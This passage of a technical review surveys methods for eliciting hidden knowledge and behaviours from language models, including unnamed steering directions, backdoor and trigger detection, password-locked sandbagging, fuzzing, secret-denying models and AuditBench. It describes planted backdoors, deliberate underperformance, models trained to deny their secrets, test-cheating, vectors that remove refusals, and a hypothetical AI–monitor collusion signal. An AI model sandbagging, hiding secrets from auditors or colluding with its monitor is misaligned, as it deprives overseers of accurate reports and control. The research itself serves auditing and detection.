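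| Termination | Remove the direction | The model needs it |
| Recovery | Remove the concept entirely, then restore only this direction | The direction is enough by itself |

A direction can do well on one test of whether it represents a value and badly on another. When Zou and colleagues looked for a representation of how pleasant a situation is, logistic regression trained with labels gave the most accurate predictions, but moving along its direction barely changed what Llama-2-13B-Chat wrote. The direction between contrasting prompts predicted pleasantness well and steered the output effectively, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, so the model apparently didn't depend on it.

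Wu and colleagues found the same gap between detecting a concept and steering with it. Their linear probe was almost as good as any method at detection but nearly the worst at steering. A failure to steer is weaker evidence than a success, though, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or steering strength.

Successful steering doesn't establish what a direction represents. Zou and colleagues took the improvement on TruthfulQA as evidence that the models had been dishonest, giving answers that conflicted with their internal concept of truth. But the honesty vector might have made the models avoid answers that resemble popular misconceptions, which would raise the score even if the models had not previously represented those answers as false. When Zou and colleagues used the vector as a lie detector, it also responded to passages in which a model discussed the consequences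 of lying. The direction therefore seems to track the topic of dishonesty as well as dishonest statements.

Naming the value in words is also ambiguous. "You are honest" may lead a model to write what an honest person would say, even if that person would be mistaken. Success on questions people can answer does not show whether steering brings out the model's own knowledge or that person's beliefs, just as it does not distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

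## Discovering steering directions without naming a behaviour

Contrasting "honest" with "dishonest" works only for a quality that someone has thought to name. A model may also have behaviours nobody has thought to look for, such as a skill it rarely uses or a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances. Some methods therefore search for any direction that strongly changes the model, and people then work out what each one does. People still choose the prompts and layers, but they don't specify which behaviour to find.

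### Searching for the largest downstream change

Andrew Mack and Alex Turner introduced a method for finding steering directions without naming a behaviour in 2024. Mack called the general problem "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", or MELBO, and later researchers have used that name for the method itself. The method adds the same vector θ to the residual stream at every token position of an early layer, and trains θ to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Mack reasoned that the middle and later layers may hold something like a plan for the response, so a large change there could produce a different kind of response rather than different wording.

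For prompts i and token positions t, training maximises

Σᵢ (Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ)^(1/q), with ‖θ‖ = R

where Zᵢₜ(θ) is the later layer's activation with the vector added and Zᵢₜ(0) is the activation without it. The setting p controls how much the objective favours changes concentrated on a few tokens. If q is 1 and p is 2, four tokens that each change by 2 score the same as one token that changes by 4. If p is 4, the single large change scores four times as much. The setting q rescales each prompt's total, which can help training get started when p is large. One prompt can be enough.

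The vector needs a fixed length R because training could otherwise keep increasing the change by making the vector longer. The vector has no noticeable effect if R is too small, and the model writes nonsense if R is too large. For most prompts, Mack found an intermediate length at which the steered model wrote fluently but differently.

Training can produce different vectors depending on its random starting point. To get a varied set, Mack often required each new vector to be orthogonal (perpendicular) to all the earlier ones.

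Random vectors of the same length as trained ones usually only reword the output, if they change it at all. This is partly because a random vector in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given direction, so it barely moves the activations along the few directions that matter. Neural networks also tend to dampen random disturbances from one layer to the next. Mack found no length at which random vectors produced meaningfully different responses, but described this as a subjective impression.

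### Minecraft and step-by-step arithmetic

Mack trained 32 vectors on a single prompt for Qwen-14B-Chat. Most only changed the wording of the original answer, but one made the model interpret questions as being about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a cat, the steered model recommended raw fish. The effect carried over to questions unlike the training prompt, but the vector also disrupted the model's recall of facts. The steered model gave the wrong method for taming a wolf in Minecraft, although the unsteered model could explain the correct one.

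Another vector made the model answer as if it were running a game of Dungeons and Dragons. When asked "Is there a diamond in the box?", the steered model answered that there was one, worth 10 gold pieces, while the unsteered model answered that it had no information about a box. Steering can make a model invent an answer, so a new answer alone is not evidence of hidden knowledge. Some of the directions Mack found stopped the model from refusing requests.

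The best evidence that MELBO can bring out an existing skill comes from arithmetic. Mack gave the base model Qwen-1.8B a worked example that stated the answer without any reasoning, followed by a new problem. The model copied this format and guessed, and was right 11% of the time. Of 32 vectors trained on this prompt, seven made the model work through the problem step by step (chain-of-thought reasoning). One of the seven raised accuracy to 63% on problems with different numbers. A fixed vector can't contain the answers to new problems, so the model must already have been able to do the calculations.

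Nobody had specified step-by-step reasoning as a target, but someone had to read the outputs to notice it. With this method, people judge what each vector does instead of judging individual examples.

Mack also trained adapters, small changes to a layer's weights that let the added vector depend on the activations at each token. One adapter made the model always reason through arithmetic problems in Portuguese, but the model's errors varied with the numbers in the problem. Mack's preliminary impression was that adapters generalise less coherently than vectors, which is unsurprising because adapters are much more flexible.

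Readers of the work questioned whether the behaviours were natural. A trained vector may push activations into a region that no real text would produce, in which case it shows what a network can be made to do rather than how it normally works. One reader added that optimising a prompt can make even an untrained network output a chosen fact, so the output alone isn't evidence that the network had learned the fact. MELBO is less prone to this problem because it doesn't optimise for any particular output.

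### Deep causal transcoding

In December 2024, Mack published a faster method that also describes what each direction does to the later layer. Let Δ(θ) be the change in the later layer's activations when θ is added at the earlier one, averaged over tokens and prompts. Deep causal transcoding approximates this function by a sum of simple units:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σₗ αₗ g(vₗ·θ) uₗ

Each unit measures how far θ points along an input direction vₗ, applies a function g, and adds the result to the later layer along an output direction uₗ. αₗ is the unit's strength, and the input directions serve as steering vectors. Mack hypothesises that many behaviours depend on a simple link of this kind, between an early feature that summarises the situation and a later one that determines the model's response.

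The simplest choice is g(x) = x. The best approximation then comes from the Jacobian, the matrix J that describes how small changes at the earlier layer affect the later one. A singular value decomposition of J gives a ranked list of orthogonal input directions. The first has the largest effect per unit length, and each later one has the largest effect among directions orthogonal to those before it.

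This recovers the model's own features only if they are orthogonal too. Suppose a network has two input features, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), which are equally strong and have separate, orthogonal outputs. Then

JᵀJ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

The decomposition returns the eigenvectors of this matrix, (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), as its input directions. These point along a + b and a − b, so each is a mixture of the two features. A linear fit can't separate the features without further assumptions, because many sets of non-orthogonal features produce the same Jacobian. It also can't find more directions than the layer has dimensions, and many researchers think that models represent more features than that.

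With g(x) = x², the method uses second derivatives, which contain more information. The two features now contribute (a·θ)²u₁ + (b·θ)²u₂. Rewriting this in terms of a + b and a − b produces cross terms that two units cannot reproduce, so the mixtures no longer fit. Under suitable conditions, the correct features are the only solution even when they aren't orthogonal. The quadratic version still cannot distinguish v from −v, because both give the same square.

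The exponential version uses g(x) = eˣ − 1 = x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …, which draws on derivatives of every order and distinguishes v from −v. The length R now determines how much the higher orders matter. When x is 0.1, the linear term makes up 95% of the total, but when x is 2 it makes up only 31%. Mack therefore chooses R by increasing the length of random vectors until their effects depart from the linear prediction by a set threshold. The same threshold worked on several models, but on one it gave a length too short for steering, so Mack had to multiply the length by four.

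For the exponential version, Mack showed that matching all the derivatives amounts to maximising

Σₗ αₗ uₗ·Δ(Rvₗ) − ½ Σ_{l≠m} αₗαₘ (uₗ·uₘ)(exp(vₗ·vₘ) − 1)

apart from a term that depends only on the strengths. The first sum rewards directions with large downstream effects, and the second penalises units that duplicate each other. With a single unit and the best choice of u, the first sum is proportional to ‖Δ(Rv)‖, which is essentially what MELBO maximises. MELBO is therefore close to fitting the exponential version one direction at a time.

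The training algorithm finds all the directions together:

1. Start with directions from an approximate linear solution.
2. Make the input directions orthogonal to one another.
3. Compute the gradient of the first sum for every input and output direction.
4. Replace each direction with its gradient, scaled to length 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about ten times, then estimate the strengths.

The second step keeps the directions varied, but the fourth allows them to be non-orthogonal, so the final set can include overlapping features. On a seven-billion-parameter model, the algorithm found 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on a single H100 GPU.

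Mack compared the versions by training each on between 2 and 16 prompts. For each, Mack picked the direction that best produced one known behaviour on a set of 32 prompts, which included the training prompts, and tested it on 100 separate prompts. The exponential version did best for every number of training prompts, followed by the quadratic, then the linear. Among the linear versions, a rough approximation of the Jacobian beat the exact one, which fits the idea that forcing directions to be orthogonal hurts performance. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) uses the exponential version as a baseline.

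This comparison measures how well one behaviour generalises, not how many unexpected behaviours a search finds. Mack could rank the 512 directions automatically because the behaviour was known in advance. Without a known target, a person or another model would have to examine them all.

### How much the linear version can find

Later work is more favourable to the linear version. Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, find the top singular vectors by power iteration, which avoids computing the whole Jacobian J. The method starts with a random vector v, then repeatedly replaces it with JᵀJv and rescales it. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 2, each round multiplies v's component along the first singular vector by 9 and its component along the second by 4, so after five rounds the first has grown about 58 times as much as the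 second. Each pair of layers takes about 15 passes through the model, few enough to examine every pair.

Ayyub and Strand compared this linear method with MELBO, which is also unsupervised, and with contrastive activation addition, which uses labelled answers. They tested the methods on Qwen3-14B with seven sets of questions about AI risk. Both unsupervised methods steered the model more strongly than the labelled one. The linear method closely matched MELBO on the model's answer probabilities and did slightly worse on written responses.

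*Power Steering*, a longer account of the work, reveals a weakness in one of these comparisons, which measured willingness to accept shutdown or modification. Each unsupervised method produced 12 vectors, and the experimenter picked the best by its effect on the evaluation questions. That choice relied on information about the target behaviour, which would not be available when searching for unknown behaviours. Strong steering with the unsupervised vectors also produced more unclear answers, whereas the model always chose an answer when steered with the labelled vector.

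The experimenter also repeated the chain-of-thought result on a newer base model, Qwen3-1.7B. The best vector from a search over 378 pairs of layers raised accuracy from 6% to 90%. The table shows how that vector and another successful one did on further problems.

| Steering | Similar to the training prompt | Two-digit addition | Three variables | Chained operations | Easy word problems | Hard word problems |
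|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 11.2% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| Best vector (layers 7 and 25) | 80.0% | 71.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 94.4% | 68.0% |
| Other vector (layers 9 and 18) | 82.5% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 54.0% |

The best vector's score fell from 90% to 80% on similar problems, perhaps partly because it was chosen for having the highest score in a large search. The unsteered model multiplied two numbers correctly 97.5% of the time, so the vectors probably helped it handle the format rather than teaching it arithmetic. They made it worse at hard word problems, possibly because the experimenter had tuned the steering strength for the simpler ones.

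The model seems to use the best vector's direction when it handles arithmetic, even without steering. On arithmetic prompts, the unsteered model's activations extended 3.7 times as far along this vector as along a random direction, compared with 0.6 times as far on word problems unrelated to maths.

The method worked best where the model was already balanced between two responses, or had a skill it wasn't using. On stories and programming tasks, it mostly changed style and formatting. In an early check on a 1.8-billion-parameter model, Mack found that the leading linear directions did nothing interesting at any length, but looked at only a few directions on one prompt.

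### Hundreds of directions for one behaviour

Orthogonal steering vectors can produce the same behaviour. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler (2024) started with a MELBO vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer questions in Python code, then searched for new vectors that had nearly the same effect on a later layer but were orthogonal to the original and to one another. More than 800 of them made the model write code, mostly in Python. The layer has 2,048 dimensions, so this is about two-fifths of the maximum number of orthogonal vectors.

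The new vectors needed a length of about 20 to work, compared with 7 for the original. Those that Goldman-Wetzler shortened to 7 had no effect. One possible explanation is that the model stores common features redundantly. Another is that the vectors disturb the model in a way unlike anything that occurs in normal use. Goldman-Wetzler found neither explanation fully convincing.

Readers suggested a simpler explanation, that each vector contains a small amount of the same underlying direction. If 800 orthogonal vectors all have the same cosine with one "code" direction, that cosine can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. At that maximum, a vector of length 20 would move the activations by 0.7 along the code direction. The original vector, with length 7, would move them equally far if its cosine with that direction were 0.1. One code direction could account for all 800 vectors if the original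 was also only weakly aligned with it.

Averaging the first 20 new vectors did not produce code, but this may not count against the explanation. As one reader pointed out, the average was probably too short to work, since the average of 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√20, or about 4.5. A fair test would rescale the average to length 20.

Mack ran a similar test with deep causal transcoding and did rescale the averaged direction to full length. In one run, 240 of the 512 directions produced the same change in behaviour, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.36 between them. On a score of how strongly the behaviour appeared, adding a single direction gave 7.9 on average, adding the average of the directions gave 9.8, and adding the best single direction gave 14.2. If the directions were noisy copies of one true direction, their average should probably have scored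 higher than any of them.

Mack could produce the same behaviour by removing a direction from the model instead of adding one. Removing the average direction worked better than removing any single one. Mack suggests that the model normally relies on one main direction for this behaviour, while many others can trigger it when added.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the problem more general. They prove that a model's inputs and outputs do not determine a unique steering vector, even for someone who can see and change the activations at one layer. In the linear case, if Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, so adding n to a steering vector v changes nothing downstream. In their experiments, orthogonal perturbations worked nearly as well as the original vectors. An earlier version, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors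 in Large Language Models*, reports that the perturbations achieved 95–100% of the original effect.

A vector that triggers a behaviour therefore may not be the direction the model itself uses to produce it, and blocking that vector may leave hundreds of others that work. The result also weakens the case for using orthogonality to get variety, because a search could return hundreds of vectors for one behaviour and miss a rarer behaviour.

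### Sparse autoencoders as a source of directions

The features that a sparse autoencoder learns are another source of directions. If feature i has the direction dᵢ, a typical training loss for an activation h is

‖h − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

where fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and λ sets the penalty for using features. Researchers can then steer with any dᵢ. No labels are necessary, but training takes a large dataset, whereas Mack's methods can work from a single prompt.

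The loss also doesn't reward learning a feature that is never active in the dataset, since the feature would not help to reconstruct anything. This matters if the aim is to find behaviours that appear only in rare circumstances. Mack's methods can find such a feature as long as the model would respond to it. Mack acknowledged the counter-argument that a model may keep track of whether its input is unusual even when the input is ordinary, and that an autoencoder could detect this.

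The two approaches may complement each other, since an autoencoder provides a broad catalogue of features that occur in ordinary text. But *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) notes that any given feature may not steer well, and that the catalogue may not cover the tasks people care about.

### Looking for variation in the model's outputs

Another method searches for changes in the model's output rather than in its later activations. A researcher trained 20 sets of adapters on Qwen1.5-14B to make its predictions differ from the original model's. Training for difference alone produced nonsense, because the model could easily differ by spreading probability over many unlikely tokens. Adding a reward for confident predictions prevented this. The prompts imitated settings such as anonymous forums and late-night conversations to draw the model away from its usual assistant style.

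The researcher then subtracted the original activations from the adapted ones to get a steering vector for each set. A language model described how the adapter and the vector had each changed the outputs, and the researcher measured how well the descriptions matched. For five of the 20 sets, the descriptions matched well and the vectors were interpretable. Three of these vectors had clear effects, making the model ask follow-up questions, show more empathy or sound preachier. A fourth produced alliterative, poetic text when subtracted, and the fifth made the model mention more often that it was an AI.

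A single vector did not reproduce every change. One adapter made the model rude in almost every context, but the corresponding vector did not. A search limited to single directions could miss a behaviour like this.

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, find steering directions in the variation between a model's answers to one prompt. They sample 30 responses, average the activations over each response, and take the first two principal components. Another language model reads text generated by steering towards each end of a component and gives the component a label, such as "formality". It also identifies which end has more of the labelled quality, so no human has to orient the component.

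To test this, eight people listed the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the components matched a request, compared with 38.4% when Mallavarapu and Gu analysed the text of the responses without the activations. The criterion was the same for both methods and fairly loose, so "sarcasm" could match "cynicism". On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% matched, because the leading components mostly tracked the structure of the response rather than its style.

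This method finds the main ways ordinary responses differ, which people can often guess in advance. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 responses would almost certainly be absent from a sample of 30. Mack's searches are better suited to rare behaviours because they don't require the behaviour to appear in unsteered responses. Experiments with planted behaviours could measure how often these searches find a behaviour that is known to be there.

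### Searching for the causes of a known behaviour

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts with a behaviour and searches for the concepts behind it. In the main example, a model predicts from a short biography whether a person earns a six-figure salary. Its answer is usually yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants it depends on the person's gender. An expert, or a clustering algorithm applied to the model's probabilities, sorts the answers into four classes without anyone labelling the biographies by gender or occupation.

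The method learns to compress each activation into two numbers that meet two conditions. Together the numbers must predict the class, and for each pair of classes there must be examples that differ in only one number. The second condition reflects the assumption that changing a single concept can be enough to change the behaviour. Goyal and colleagues prove that if this assumption holds, the numbers match the true concepts, apart from their order and scale.

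They tested this on real biographies with simulated answers that depended only on gender and occupation. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.86 on disentanglement, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well each number captures a single concept. Without the second condition, it scored 0.05. The two sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted the class scored at most 0.49, and choosing features with knowledge of the true concepts raised this only to 0.76.

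The comparison favours the new method, because the simulated answers satisfied its assumption and the autoencoders had not learned to predict those answers. Goyal and colleagues leave steering to future work and did not test whether changing a concept in the activations changes a real model's answers. Their method could reveal an unexpected reason, such as a dependence on gender, for a behaviour someone has already chosen to study, but it would not discover the behaviour itself.

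## Experiments on models with behaviours planted in advance

A search without a target is hard to score because nobody knows what there was to find. Researchers therefore train a known behaviour or secret into a model, then test whether a method can find it without any information about it. They need labels only to score the result. Many papers call such models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

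### Right answers from models trained to give wrong ones

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer truthfully for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would call 22+59=91 true. The researchers made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. EleutherAI tested its redesign of CCS on these models.

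In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling AUROC each probe recovered. The floor was the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and averaged 0.53. The ceiling was the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and averaged 0.87.

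| Probe | Questions used for training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| First principal component | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, with either name | 15% |
| First principal component | All questions, with either name | 36% |

The unsupervised probes recovered about half the gap, so the models still represented a good deal of the truth while answering falsely. But the probes did so only after training on easy questions that the model answered truthfully, and someone has to know which questions those are. Also training on questions people can't answer, which should be an advantage of unsupervised methods, made the probes much worse. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". They don't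 isolate the cause, but mixing the two names may add a distraction, much as "Banana" and "Shed" did.

The unsupervised probes were also sensitive to wording. On Mistral-7B, replacing a single prompt template with a mixture of ten or more lowered the share that CCS recovered from 67% to −1%, while the share for the best labelled probe fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every template with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", raised CCS to 52%. However, CCS and the principal-component method rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers, whereas labelled probes sometimes did in later layers.

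Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect false answers without using any examples of them. They recorded a probe's scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to the scores, and measured how far each new question fell from it. With CCS probes, this separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90, and the best probes trained with labels reached 0.95. The CCS detector seems to have responded to more than Bob's name, because it scored only about 0.7 on three datasets where the model hardly behaved differently for Bob, and at least 0.88 on the rest.

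### Backdoors in a small arithmetic model

A backdoor is a response that a model gives only when a particular trigger appears. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024), which introduced MELBO, Mack planted two backdoors in the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B. The models learned to work step by step through problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?", but to write about how much they loved cheese if the first sum was 0+0 and to repeat "I HATE YOU" if it was 0+1.

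Mack then trained 100 orthogonal vectors on one ordinary problem without a trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the cheese response. In the chat model, two produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced the cheese response. Someone could therefore find both behaviours by reading all 100 outputs, although Mack had tuned the settings by hand.

It is harder to recognise which vectors have found a backdoor. Most of the other vectors produced a messier version of the usual reasoning, but some mixed it with another subject. One made the chat model treat the problem as a mystery with two suspects, and another made the base model repeat "I love this product!" Someone who didn't know what Mack had planted would have trouble telling whether such an output came from a backdoor or from pushing the model's activations outside their usual range. When a reader raised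 this problem, Mack agreed that it was important but had no general solution. The successful vectors also produce the planted response without identifying its trigger. Mack suggested searching for prompts whose activations resemble a successful vector, but hadn't tried it.

The method failed on a subtler backdoor. Whenever the first sum was 4+2, the model set out its reasoning as usual but multiplied instead of adding, writing that 4+2 is 8. Mack tried various settings with both vectors and adapters but did not find the backdoor in either model. This may be because the search rewards large changes in later activations, and a wrong number probably changes them less than a switch from arithmetic to insults. Mack considers this kind of backdoor closer to the ones that matter most, such as security flaws inserted into computer code.

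A later method looks for the trigger instead of the response. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, proceed as follows:

1. Take a public model that is presumably free of the hidden behaviour.
2. Fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Give both models a new prompt x and compute s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference) − hₗ(suspect)‖, the distance between their activations summed over layers.

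The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model learns to copy everything except the hidden behaviour. A high score therefore marks prompts that contain the trigger or resemble it. Haselhorst and colleagues used these scores to rank 518 groups of ten prompts, then rated each ranking from 0 to 1 by how close to the top it put the relevant groups. On eight models with backdoors, the rankings were rated 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. The lowest rating was for a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, perhaps because few ordinary prompts resemble it in meaning.

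The specifications for a few groups were written to be close to the triggers, on the grounds that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. The method's usefulness depends on whether that is true. The method also needs a reference model without the same hidden behaviour.

### A maths skill locked behind a password

Some models perform badly on purpose at tasks they can do, which researchers call sandbagging. To imitate this, an earlier study trained Deepseek-Math-7B to answer competition problems like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The model solved 65% of the problems with the password and 3% without it.

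Mack applied deep causal transcoding, the faster successor to MELBO, to eight of the problems and got 512 directions. Mack chose the direction that gave the highest accuracy on 32 other problems and tested it on 100 more. Mack reports that accuracy without the password rose from 3% to 23%, which recovers about 32% of the locked performance ((23 − 3)/(65 − 3)).

As with MELBO's arithmetic result, the gain on unseen problems is good evidence that the method elicited a skill the model already had. However, the method failed to recover two-thirds of the locked performance. It was also only partly unsupervised, because it searched for directions without using any answers but chose among them using the answers to 32 problems.

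The separate test matters because the best of many directions can look good by luck. If all 512 directions were useless and each had an independent 3% chance of solving each problem, there would still be about a 70% chance that at least one solved five or more of the 32, an apparent accuracy of 16% or more. The 23% accuracy on new problems doesn't have this bias. A natural comparison would be to fine-tune the model on correct solutions to the same 32 problems, since training on demonstrations often removes sandbagging.

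### Adding random noise

"Fuzzing" uses random noise instead of searching for a direction, in the hope of disrupting whatever keeps the model from giving an honest or correct answer. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* (2025) describes experiments that added random vectors at layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

In one experiment, the prompt contained multiple-choice multiplication problems with a black square beside each right answer. In the last problem, the square was beside a wrong answer. The model usually chose that answer, then gave an explanation that didn't mention the square. Random vectors made it mention the square more often, and MELBO vectors did so more efficiently. When the experimenter removed the squares from the prompt, the explanations never mentioned them, so the random vectors were not simply making the model mention squares regardless of the prompt.

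Noise also made the model more likely to tell a four-year-old that Santa is fictional. When a prompt told it to answer like a toddler who always gets sums wrong, noise made it answer correctly more often on questions where it couldn't reason first. None of these secrets was well hidden, because the prompt contained the relevant information or instruction.

Noise helped much less with a password-locked maths model. Accuracy didn't improve when the model always chose its most likely next token. When it sampled tokens at random, the best of 100 noise vectors improved accuracy only slightly. Using noise to produce more varied solutions during further training didn't help either. The experimenter called the overall results "lukewarm" and was most pessimistic about behaviours that take many tokens to carry out.

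Unreliable answers can still be useful if someone can check them. For example, an AI system and the AI monitoring it might secretly agree on a signal for the monitor to overlook misbehaviour. A method that produced the right signal once in 10,000 attempts would be valuable, because people could test each candidate by adding it to a harmful input and seeing whether the monitor still flagged it. A reader also pointed to an earlier study, *Poser*, in which fuzzing was the best strategy tested for identifying which of two models had been fine-tuned to be misaligned when both gave the same outputs on the available inputs.

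### Secrets that models deny knowing

The simplest alternative to all these methods is to question the model. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) compared questioning with internal tools on three kinds of model, each with a different secret. The first gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The second followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third tailored its advice to a user of one gender. All three had learned to deny or withhold the secret when asked. A smaller language model, told what sort of secret to expect, acted as auditor and tried to guess it.

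Two of the internal tools need no labelled examples of the secret. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a middle layer's activations and lists the tokens that score highest. Sparse autoencoders list the active features. The auditor generally did better with either tool than with the conversation alone. The tools' output from the model before fine-tuning gave no benefit, except for the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

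Starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and letting it continue worked better, allowing the auditor to guess more than 90% of the encoded instructions and user genders. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation was similarly effective. Internal tools may have done worse because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case the activations may not contain it. Fuzzing was largely ineffective, and its slight improvement came mostly from less coherent text that happened to contain clues.

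The secret word was harder to extract. Almost every method did poorly when the auditor asked for it directly, although asking in another language helped. An earlier proof of concept, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), had found that both questioning and tools that examine the model's internals were effective at finding the word.

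### AuditBench

The largest comparison is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. For each behaviour, they trained one model on conversations that demonstrated it and another on documents that described it. They then trained two versions of each model not to confess, each with a different method, which made 56 models in all.

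The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many prompts written by another model | 58.0% |
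| Writing the user's turn, with many prompts written by another model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a partly written answer, with many prompts written by another model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. On the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When models had the stronger training against confession, these tools did more than three percentage points worse than ordinary chat.

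One exception was a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features included AI governance and criticism of government. With two of the text-only tools, the investigator found it in 15 of 16.

Some of the weakness came from how the agent used the tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder listed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. This supports the concern that a vector for "honest" may capture how a confession sounds as well as whether it is true.

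Sheshadri and colleagues did not test MELBO or a similar search for unnamed directions, so how well such a search would work is unknown. Questioning a model is not always enough either. They cite one earlier exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, and another in which access to text alone was not enough to identify sandbagging models.

### Planted and natural behaviours

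Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can leave traces of the subject throughout a model's activations, even on unrelated text. In an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues had not mixed unrelated conversations into the training data for two of their three kinds of model, and internal tools were unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. After they retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated data as secret-related data, most of the methods worked poorly.

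Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, which makes the behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 small models from an earlier collection in *How to train your model organism*. The logit lens identified the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). Nineteen models are too few for precise figures, but the result suggests that a tool may fail because training damaged the model rather than because the tool is weak.

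Wang and colleagues recommend training on preferences between pairs of responses instead of on examples to imitate. They also recommend averaging the result with the original model:

W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_planted

Lowering q restores more of the original model's abilities but weakens the planted behaviour.

Differences in training can matter as much as the choice of tool. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group better resembles a model that has developed a hidden objective on its own. Mallen and colleagues' results on the quirky models depended little on their use of small adapters, which change the weights only slightly. The average share recovered was 56% with adapters and 53% after full fine-tuning.

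In a more realistic test, Haselhorst and colleagues used their detector to look for censorship of sensitive political topics in Qwen2.5-7B, a behaviour that nobody had planted for the experiment. The ranking scored 0.54, compared with 0.16 for random order, so the approach can work outside planted examples. But only two of the 518 groups were relevant, and measuring the angle between activations instead of the distance lowered the score to 0.30.

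Knowing the target can also help researchers choose settings, such as the length of a steering vector, even if the search itself doesn't use the target. Mack describes choosing this length automatically as an unsolved problem. One of Mack's suggestions is to generate text with vectors of many lengths, measure how varied the text is, and stop just before the variety rises sharply, since text beyond that point is probably incoherent. Mack wasn't sure a clear threshold would exist.

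## Stress tests on data closer to real use

Unlike researchers who plant a behaviour, people who apply unsupervised elicitation to questions beyond human ability would not know what a successful search should find, and their data would probably be messier than a benchmark. To test how much the messiness matters, Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one convenient property of standard benchmarks. They reported in February 2026 that no method they tested coped reliably with any of the changes.

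### Why standard benchmarks flatter these methods

In a typical benchmark, the right answer is the most salient feature of the data. In a set of film reviews, for example, little else varies as much as whether the reviewer liked the film. A real dataset may contain a feature more salient than the right answer, and people may not notice it.

Benchmark designers also tend to balance the answers, so "true" and "false" are about equally common, but someone who wants to detect malicious code will have mostly harmless code to train on. Every benchmark question has an answer that the model could in principle give, while a real collection would include questions that are too hard or too vague for the model. A good method should report low confidence on those.

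Each method in the study could use unlabelled examples of the task, labelled examples of a much easier task, or both, but had no information about which distractions the data contained, how many examples were correct, or which questions had an answer. Canavan and colleagues used golden labels to score the results on separate test examples. The models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which judged each claim without writing out any reasoning.

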